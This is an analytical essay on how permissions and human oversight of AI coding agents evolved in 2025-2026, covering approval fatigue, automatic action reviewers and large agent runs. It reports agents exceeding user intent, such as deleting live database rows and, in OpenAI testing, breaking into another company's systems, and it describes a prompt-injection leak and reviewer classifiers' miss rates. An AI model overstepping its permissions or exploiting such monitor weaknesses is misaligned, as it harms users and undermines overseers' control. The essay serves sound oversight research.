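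The coding agents of 2025 combined all of these abilities. Claude Code appeared as a preview in February and OpenAI's cloud version of Codex in May, and both could edit a project, run its tests and try again until the tests passed. The cloud version of Codex at first ran in a sandbox without internet access, which was a sensible precaution. But some jobs require an agent to download components or reach an outside service, so less than three weeks later OpenAI let users turn on internet access, though it stayed off by default.

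This history supports Gwern's prediction that people would want agents more than advisers. But nearly five years passed between the first time a model was connected to a command line and the first popular product, and caution explains only part of the delay. People connected models to tools as soon as they could, but didn't start to rely on them until the models were good enough.

### Why permissions pile up

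Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that people notice when they lack a permission but overlook one they don't need. Agents make this worse because they usually start with somebody else's permissions. Parkinson and colleagues explain that an agent reaches files and services through controls designed for people and ordinary programs. It often acts under its user's account, so it immediately receives all the access the user has, which may have built up over years of different duties.

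Broad credentials are also easier to issue than narrow ones. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a website where programmers keep their projects, called repositories. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools. If the user signed in with a broad token of GitHub's older type, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. For a user with 25 repositories, the assistant has roughly 1,000 combinations of tool and repository available, and the task needs two of them.

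GitHub also offers a newer token that can be limited to reading a single repository, which would be enough for the summary. But the next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. The programmer can create a new token for each task or a single broad token that covers them all.

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. An agent that can read strangers' text, access private data and send information out may follow these instructions and leak the data. The programmer Simon Willison calls these three abilities the "lethal trifecta". In May 2025, security researchers reported that an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository could lead an agent to publish the contents of its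 user's private repositories. A person who approves tools one at a time can easily give an agent all three abilities without noticing, since no single tool looks alarming.

Removing an agent's permissions is usually nobody's job. When an employee leaves, the personnel department tells the IT department to close the account, but nobody sends a similar message when an agent finishes a task. Whoever deletes an old credential also gets no thanks for it, and risks being blamed for breaking something that still depends on it.

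Parkinson and colleagues propose removing permissions automatically. Under their scheme, an agent has a small permanent set of permissions and borrows others for a limited time, drawing on a budget that refills. Permission to read might have a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. Borrowing uses more of the budget as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. If the agent already has a fraction φ of the combination, the multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 with one of the three parts of the trifecta and 3 with two. The system refuses the third part regardless of how much budget remains. The agent can see how much budget each permission would use, so in principle it can choose a way to do the job that uses less and return permissions it no longer needs.

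The idea of charging for risky access goes back at least to a 2004 report for the American intelligence community, which proposed it for human employees. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether agents would respond sensibly to prices. Their scheme also lets the owner enlarge the permanent set when an agent keeps asking for the same thing, and they warn that individually reasonable additions could accumulate there too. The problem might then return more slowly, though at least one person would be approving the additions.

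### How much access goes unused

Two figures from ordinary computing suggest how far this can go. The first is from Microsoft's 2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report, which found that identities (the accounts of people or programs) used only 1 percent of their permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite it as one vendor's analysis, and Microsoft announced the finding together with new features of its own identity products. An unused permission may also still be necessary. An engineer may need the right to restore a backup and not use it for three years. Cloud services also divide access into thousands of tiny permissions, so an administrator's account can contain a huge number of unused ones, many of them harmless.

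In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, Igibek Koishybayev and colleagues examined 447,000 GitHub workflows, small programs that test or publish a project's code, and found that 99.8 percent had more permissions than they needed. Most programmers hadn't chosen these permissions. At the time, GitHub let a workflow both read and write unless someone asked for less, and hardly anyone did. GitHub changed the default to read-only in February 2023, but left existing projects as they were.

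Unneeded access has done less damage than its extent might suggest, because the people and programs that have it mostly don't use it. A workflow repeats the same few steps, and an accountant with access to the engineering files has no reason to open them. An agent chooses each action as it goes, and may try anything its credentials allow if the obvious route fails. Old permissions that were safe because they were rarely used are therefore less safe when an agent has them.

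### Programmer, employer and vendor

The programmer who gives an agent a broad credential, their employer and the agent's vendor have different incentives. Suppose the credential saves the programmer half an hour a week, worth £25 to the firm, but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each week of a £1 million loss. The expected cost is £100 a week, so the firm should refuse. But the programmer notices the time saved every week, while the loss would occur on average once in about 190 years. A firm with 200 such programmers can expect about one loss a year.

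The employer has the best reason to be careful, because it pays for any accident and could in principle see all the access its agents have. In practice, it can easily count finished tasks but may have no list of the credentials its agents use. It has also paid for the agents and wants to see them working.

Customers judge an agent by whether it finishes the job, so one that keeps stopping for permission looks worse than a rival that doesn't. But a vendor also loses customers if its agent does serious damage in public. Optional settings, such as internet access in Codex, partly reconcile these pressures because the vendor can advertise the ability while leaving customers to choose whether to turn it on.

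Some vendors ask for much more. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first when a company's software fails. They would investigate, repair what they could and wake a person only for problems they could not solve. Tane has started a company based on this idea. Hochstein points out that such repairs are control actions on a live system, and that agents are arguably the most complex software people have ever built. The ferry firm first gave its assistant the database credential during a night-time repair, with an engineer watching. Tane's proposal would remove the engineer from most repairs, although even Tane predicts that "most teams won't do this".

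With several parties involved, each can blame another. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate them, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, which would give someone a reason to prevent it. Choosing who should be accountable is difficult, and they make no strong recommendation.

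### Rehberger: "it worked last time"

In December 2025, Johann Rehberger argued that the whole AI industry was normalising deviance, as NASA had done before the Challenger disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his main argument. Language models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has planted some of the text they read, yet vendors let the models' output trigger actions with real consequences. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, Rehberger argues, vendors "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and become less careful or drop human oversight.

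A short record without accidents is weak evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent has a chance *p* of causing an accident on any given night, the chance of *n* nights in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 such nights, a firm can therefore be fairly confident only that *p* is below 3 percent, and at 3 percent it would have about eleven accidents a year. Much longer records are better evidence, and the industry as a whole has them, but they apply only if conditions stay the same. A spring without accidents when the agent had read-only access is almost no evidence about an autumn when it has a credential that can delete bookings. It is also weak evidence about attacks, because attackers may not have tried yet.

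The comparison with NASA is imperfect because NASA's engineers knowingly departed from their own standard, while many firms that use agents never set one. AutoGPT's continuous mode is a closer match, because users could read the warning and still switch the mode on. Rehberger's argument describes how organisations can place more trust in a system than the evidence supports, but it doesn't measure how many have done so. Willison worried that nobody would take prompt injection seriously until it had caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

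### The case that adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect organisations to be much more careful than this. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It treats inventing a method, building products with it and adopting those products as separate stages. There is a limit to how fast each stage can happen, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades. They analyse highly consequential tasks separately, and think organisations extend AI's role slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They expect people to stay in control, and supervising AI to become a growing part of many jobs.

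*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published that September, adds that better models cannot remove most of these limits, because the limits are institutional. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems this causes are well known. Slides by Narayanan make a similar point, reporting that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures date from 2024, before the main coding agents, and they measure how much people use AI, which is a poor guide to what they let it access. The ferry firm's assistant, for example, had a credential that it needed for only twenty minutes.

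Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of their view in 2026, after agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. In their 2025 guide, they had thought that controlling AI did not seem particularly hard. By September 2026, they called it important and unsolved, though they maintained that known methods would have prevented the incident. This is a substantial concession, because an AI company should understand the risks of its own agents better than a hospital or a bank does.

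Kapoor and Narayanan kept the rest of their position. They argue that the agents' misbehaviour became public while it was still far from causing serious harm, and that even the relatively small harms drew a fierce reaction. It is unclear whether that reaction will change how companies behave. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restated the main thesis that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. The three still expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they think existing institutions need serious reform. They also see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones. That gap would help explain why programmers, whose tests either pass or fail, have handed over so much work to AI so soon.

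Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate an organisation's official decisions from those of individuals. The limits on the speed of adoption apply when an organisation adopts something officially, with a budget, a legal review and new procedures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can skip these steps. An engineer can also skip them by editing a settings file. A bank might spend two years deciding whether agents may approve loans, while its programmers give their coding agents access to the loan database in an afternoon.

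### What would settle it

Figures on how many people use agents can't show which of the two views is right, because use would grow under both. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people in this debate disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now, and their new research organisation with Bommasani plans to measure the speed. A useful record for the narrower question about access would be a dated list of what different kinds of firms permitted agents to do, with the reason for each change.

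If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, new permissions should mostly follow a test or a review, and should come later at a hospital than at a games studio. If Rehberger is right, the best predictor of new permissions will be the number of weeks since the last problem, whether or not anyone has run a test. Withdrawals of permissions matter as much as grants, because firms that are adapting would be expected to revoke permissions after a near miss and also when a project ends without incident. Comparing the access a firm has officially approved with the credentials its agents can actually use would also help, since a large gap would mean that adoption is fast even though official approval is slow. Cloud companies already have many of the records needed for this. Microsoft could repeat its 1 percent calculation for agents alone and publish the result every year.

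## 2025 to 2026: approval prompts and why people stop using them

Anthropic publishes figures on how often people still use the approval prompt, but not on what its customers' agents can reach. In 2025 the prompt was the standard safeguard in both Claude Code and Codex. By the end of 2026, Anthropic had replaced it as the default and OpenAI was offering an alternative, partly because both companies had evidence that many users were approving requests without reading them.

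### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which covered millions of interactions, gives figures for both auto-approval and interruptions. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Users with about ten sessions behind them interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

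Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But Anthropic also mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and everyone started with manual approval, so any change of setting had to be away from it. The heaviest users may also have been unusual from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

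People most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or correct it, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. An interruption therefore doesn't mean that somebody prevented harm. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents both the rise among customers and the fall among staff as good news. Both may be, but if so, the number of interventions is a weak measure of the quality of oversight.

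The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

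The nearly one million tool calls that a model classified for Anthropic came from customers' own software. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 percent seemed to involve a person in some way. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67 percent of calls) than in the simplest (87 percent). The model classified each call separately and sometimes wrongly classified a call as involving a person, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. These calls are separate from the Claude Code sessions, so the 0.8 percent that looked irreversible doesn't measure how often Claude Code users on auto-approve let something irreversible happen.

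### Approval fatigue

Users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve. This differs from automation bias, since a tired user may not particularly trust the agent and may just want the prompts to stop.

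A high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is tired, because a perfectly attentive person would also approve 99 percent of requests if 99 in 100 were harmless. Anthropic's data offer better evidence. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, but only 3 percent of requests for permission. This evidence is still imperfect, since people may reject a safe plan that they dislike.

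For *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, since people don't like to admit it. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

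Reviewing an agent's code carefully does not seem to make developers careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), asking about seven kinds of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64 percent often approved at least one kind without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so code review would not catch it.

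Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might hear of more incidents and also approve more, but the association remained after they adjusted for usage. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action. The percentages are rough because the sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but they give little reason to expect that warnings alone would make people read the prompts.

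OpenAI describes what happens when people get frustrated with prompts. Codex's default mode lets it read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands within a sandbox. Other actions, including many trivial network requests, have to wait for the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, list three ways in which this can make users less safe:

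- They switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox's limits altogether.
- They write rules that are far too broad. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost any program written in that language.
- They approve commands they don't understand, because they lack the expertise, are tired, or both.

Claude Code's users do much the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

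Even a user who reads every prompt carefully may approve a command without knowing that it will delete a folder, because many prompts give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on auto-approve. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both.

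### When a review is worth its cost

OpenAI has published an illustrative snapshot of its own Codex use that suggests how much work approval prompts can create. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed a review. An automatic reviewer refused seven of those. In manual mode, each of the 720 would have interrupted somebody. At an assumed 30 seconds each, reading them would take six hours, or about 51 minutes per refusal.

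Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the refusals prevent. Let *p* be the chance that a requested action is harmful, *q* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* the loss if it goes ahead and *c* the cost of one review. A review then pays for itself if

*p × q × L > c*

Suppose all seven refused actions were harmful, so that *p* is 7/720, and a programmer's time costs £50 an hour. A 30-second review costs about 42p. If reviews always catch harmful actions, they pay for themselves when the average loss from a harmful action is more than £43. Losing a customer database would cost a firm far more than that, so a firm facing that risk should want somebody to read the prompts.

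But the programmer who reads approval prompts, like the one who issues a broad credential, may bear only a small part of the loss. If that part is a hundredth, careful reading is worth the programmer's trouble only when the average loss exceeds about £4,300. The table also includes a quick glance, which I assume lasts eight seconds and catches 13.6 percent of harmful actions, based on two experiments described below.

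| Who decides | Kind of review | Cost of one review | Harm caught | Share of the loss they bear | Review pays if the average loss is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Careful | 42p | 100% | 100% | £43 |
| Firm | Glance | 11p | 13.6% | 100% | £84 |
| Programmer | Careful | 42p | 100% | 1% | £4,300 |
| Programmer | Glance | 11p | 13.6% | 1% | £8,400 |

On these numbers, glancing is a worse use of time than reading, because it reduces the harm caught by more than it reduces the time spent. The same problem arises between a firm and the public. If the ferry firm's agent deletes a booking, the firm refunds the ticket, but the passenger may miss a funeral. A firm that counts only the refund will review too little, even if its programmers do exactly what it wants.

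The calculation leaves out the cost of waiting, which makes manual approval nearly useless for overnight runs, however valuable the review might be.

It also treats *q* as fixed, but in practice people catch a smaller share of dangerous requests as the prompts multiply. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe. This result comes from modelling, not from a study of people. Suppose 500 requests include five dangerous ones, and a filter can pick out 20 requests that include four of the five. A reviewer who sees only those 20 and catches 17 percent of dangerous requests will stop 0.7 on average. A reviewer who sees all 500, and whose catch rate falls from 17 to 5 percent after the first 50, will stop about 0.3.

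Companies that sell agents have reached similar conclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity called approval fatigue a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person.

### A second model as the reviewer

OpenAI and Anthropic both decided to have another model review the agent's actions. This makes *c* very small, and a model doesn't get bored.

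OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. When Codex tries to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent considers the user's request, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or refuses the action. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat a refusal as an obstacle, so a model with no other job should make the decision. The reviewing agent gives a reason when it refuses, and in more than half of cases Codex then finds an acceptable way to continue. In the snapshot, Codex did so after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three. The user was therefore interrupted three times, when in manual mode it would have been 720.

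Auto-review correctly refused 90.3 percent of actions in a set of artificial cases where an agent goes further than its user wanted. OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security or defend against a model that deliberately hides its aims, and that testers got it to approve actions it should have refused.

Anthropic had introduced auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026, as Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, noted that day. It sorts actions into three groups. Reading and searching go ahead, as does anything the user's narrower rules allow. So do edits inside the project's folder, which the user can inspect and undo. A classifier checks everything else in two stages:

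1. A fast check answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. In tests it blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions.
2. If the fast check blocks an action, the model reasons about it at more length. This reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 percent.

The second stage makes the tool pleasant to use, but it also causes the classifier to miss more of the actions it should block. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The fast check alone missed 6.6 percent of them, and the two stages together missed 17 percent. With so few cases, the true two-stage rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

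The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action it should block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic said in March that auto mode was a big improvement for someone who had been bypassing all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who read every prompt carefully.

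### The change of default in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. It justified the change with evidence that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it had tested.

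The first figure comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, though some news reports called the command disguised. Approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 13.6 percent (143) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands (937). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

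This is good evidence that people click through prompts, but engineers at work probably refuse more than 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that nothing in a test could do real damage. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for why testers got worse during a session. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes don't explain this drop as easily, because the stakes were the same throughout.

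The other figure comes from real sessions in May and June 2026. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the customers had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

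These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the chance of harm in an ordinary session. They also can't show which mode is safer without the share of sessions flagged in each, which Anthropic does not give. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead of the lower one. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

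The experiment is therefore the better of the two. Together with the classifier's results on the 52 real cases, it is fairly strong evidence that auto mode catches more than a typical user does. Neither compares auto mode with an attentive engineer, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The ferry firm's assistant makes changes of that kind, but a programmer who accepts the default may never read the recommendation.

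Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode. It reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, and longer runs make its newest models more useful. This interest is a reason to want outside researchers to repeat the safety results, though it doesn't make those results wrong.

### Rules that people write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to have people decide beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the person had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

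One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. The third group wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest of the seven unrequested actions, about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for those who approved everything individually and 54 percent for those with the model. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the people who wrote rules and those who approved everything individually was statistically reliable.

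The rules had little effect because most postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then usually said yes when the assistant asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two unwanted actions without affecting any necessary one, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Participants in all three groups still felt they had a lot of control.

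In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved them 46 percent of the time. Even if an automatic reviewer catches every unrequested action, some can still go ahead when a person makes the final decision. Claude Code's auto mode partly avoids this by sending a refusal back to the agent before asking the user.

Yan's participants had nothing real at stake, and some of their approvals were probably not mistakes. The study counted calling the airport to confirm a flight as an unrequested action, but 88 percent of the first group allowed it, perhaps because they liked the idea. People in that group spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, so the 30 seconds assumed earlier may be too high. At that rate, OpenAI's 720 reviews would take about an hour and a half.

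### Is oversight eroding, or moving somewhere better?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take the pessimistic view that people are losing the ability to oversee agents at all, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to agents, and add that companies often train models on users' responses, so careless approvals could shape later models. They want designers to add deliberate pauses, and employers to rotate reviewers and give them practice. Much of their evidence about lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it only suggests what might happen to people who supervise agents.

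On the optimistic reading, people who stop using approval prompts are giving up a check that never worked well and using their attention where it does more good. Experienced users interrupt agents more often than new users do, and people reject many of the plans agents propose. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6 percent of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69.2 percent interrupted or redirected agents while they were running. Anthropic accordingly advises governments not to require approval of every action.

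In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve requests with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20 percent of all respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents did. This is the best evidence for the pessimistic reading, that people are paying less attention rather than moving it to other safeguards, although a survey taken at one time can't show how anyone's habits have changed.

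Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, offer a more useful test than the number of approvals. They give four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret what it is doing, including the steps along the way.
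- **Control:** the user can limit its tools and data, and rule out some courses of action.
- **Intervention:** the user can stop or correct it in time.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh think companies put most of their effort into intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than an understandable account of what an agent has done. In one experiment they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Checking their work would have meant reading 7,230 words.

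Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory shows that a check of the final result can miss errors in how an agent reached it. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer passed because it was within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered only when they went through its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to the average. An approval prompt would not have caught this either, because the agent did nothing that needed permission.

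By this test, approval prompts gave users a chance to intervene but often not the knowledge to use it. Automatic review makes intervention faster and more reliable for dangerous commands. It does little to help users see what the agent is doing, and they may see less, because a programmer who approved 720 actions at least saw them. That is probably a good trade for someone who watches the agent and can undo its work. In an overnight run, the result depends on the limits somebody set beforehand and on whether anyone reads the log.

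Passi and Singh therefore want employers to give named people the time, expertise and authority to stop an agent, revoke its credentials and examine its records. They warn that users who lack these become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no real means of preventing. The programmer at the ferry firm who turned on auto-approve in July could easily be blamed in this way.

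## 2025 to 2026: longer runs and more compute

The ferry firm left ten agents working overnight. In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on a single mathematics problem, which they solved 88 hours after the first ones started. Later that month, Anthropic announced a discovery from its agents' search of DNA databases. The search took less than a day and, according to Anthropic, involved no human input. Few firms could afford a run the size of OpenAI's, but a small company has many of the same reasons to give its agents more time and computing power.

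### What extra time and compute buy

A model that writes out more reasoning before it answers can test an idea, notice that it fails and try another. An agent that runs for hours can do the same with real experiments. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, agents run overnight to improve the driving software's scores on the company's own tests. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three of its customers, describes an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left an engineer three sets of code changes to review in the morning.

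Extra compute also allows repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *P*)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds one time in sixteen therefore has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. But its owner needs a way to pick out the good answer, such as tests or a program that checks proofs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of the recent discoveries made with AI were in areas where verification is relatively fast.

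Retries help less than the formula suggests, because an agent tends to fail at the same tasks every time. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, reports results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retries could have raised its success rate to about two thirds at most.

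Running agents in parallel finishes the attempts sooner, and can make them more varied if each group starts from a different idea. In a project to design new proteins, Anthropic gave its models up to 12,500 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s in a 48-hour session, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The maximum is equivalent to about 260 chips running the whole time.

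### Two runs in September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's agents proved that, under these equations, a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

The run grew as results came in. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the effort began on 1 September, after staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, along with some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier questions, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave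 them the new result to build on. The agents switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available partway through. A useful result had led OpenAI to commit more resources within days, although in this case the people in charge knew the total and chose it.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work by one agent. The true figure is lower because many agents joined after the first launch. While solving the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments models write in. If a token is three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 740 years to read everything.

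OpenAI's staff therefore steered groups of agents instead of following individual ones. They used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and put them into new prompts. They also didn't have to read the messages to trust the proof, because GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

But Lean checks only the proof, so it would accept a valid one from an agent that had also tried to open files it wasn't allowed to open. OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation to control the agents' behavior, and gave them a stored copy of the internet to read. Developers can give agents a very large amount of compute without giving them wide permissions. Here, *N* in the formula for expected harm was enormous, but the restrictions on tools helped keep *d* low.

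The DNA search was smaller and, according to Anthropic, had less human direction. Anthropic's scientists asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and supplied a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search took 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours. One agent planned and carried out each task while a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They scored 3,564 families of candidate proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review. The search probably used far less than 20,000 agent-hours, which is roughly the total if every session had run for the full 21.5 hours.

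An agent made the discovery during a detour from its task. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it noticed a pattern of repeats resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. A narrower brief might have ruled out the detour. Such detours carry little risk when an agent is only reading a database, but they are riskier when it can change a company's live systems.

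People can easily read nineteen reports, but the reports don't show what the agents overlooked or wrongly dismissed. Checking that would mean going through the other sessions. How independently the agents worked is also in dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes "only high-level direction from our scientists". Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher who calls the finding essentially the same as unpublished work from the University of Copenhagen, thinks people probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

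### How long a task can a model finish?

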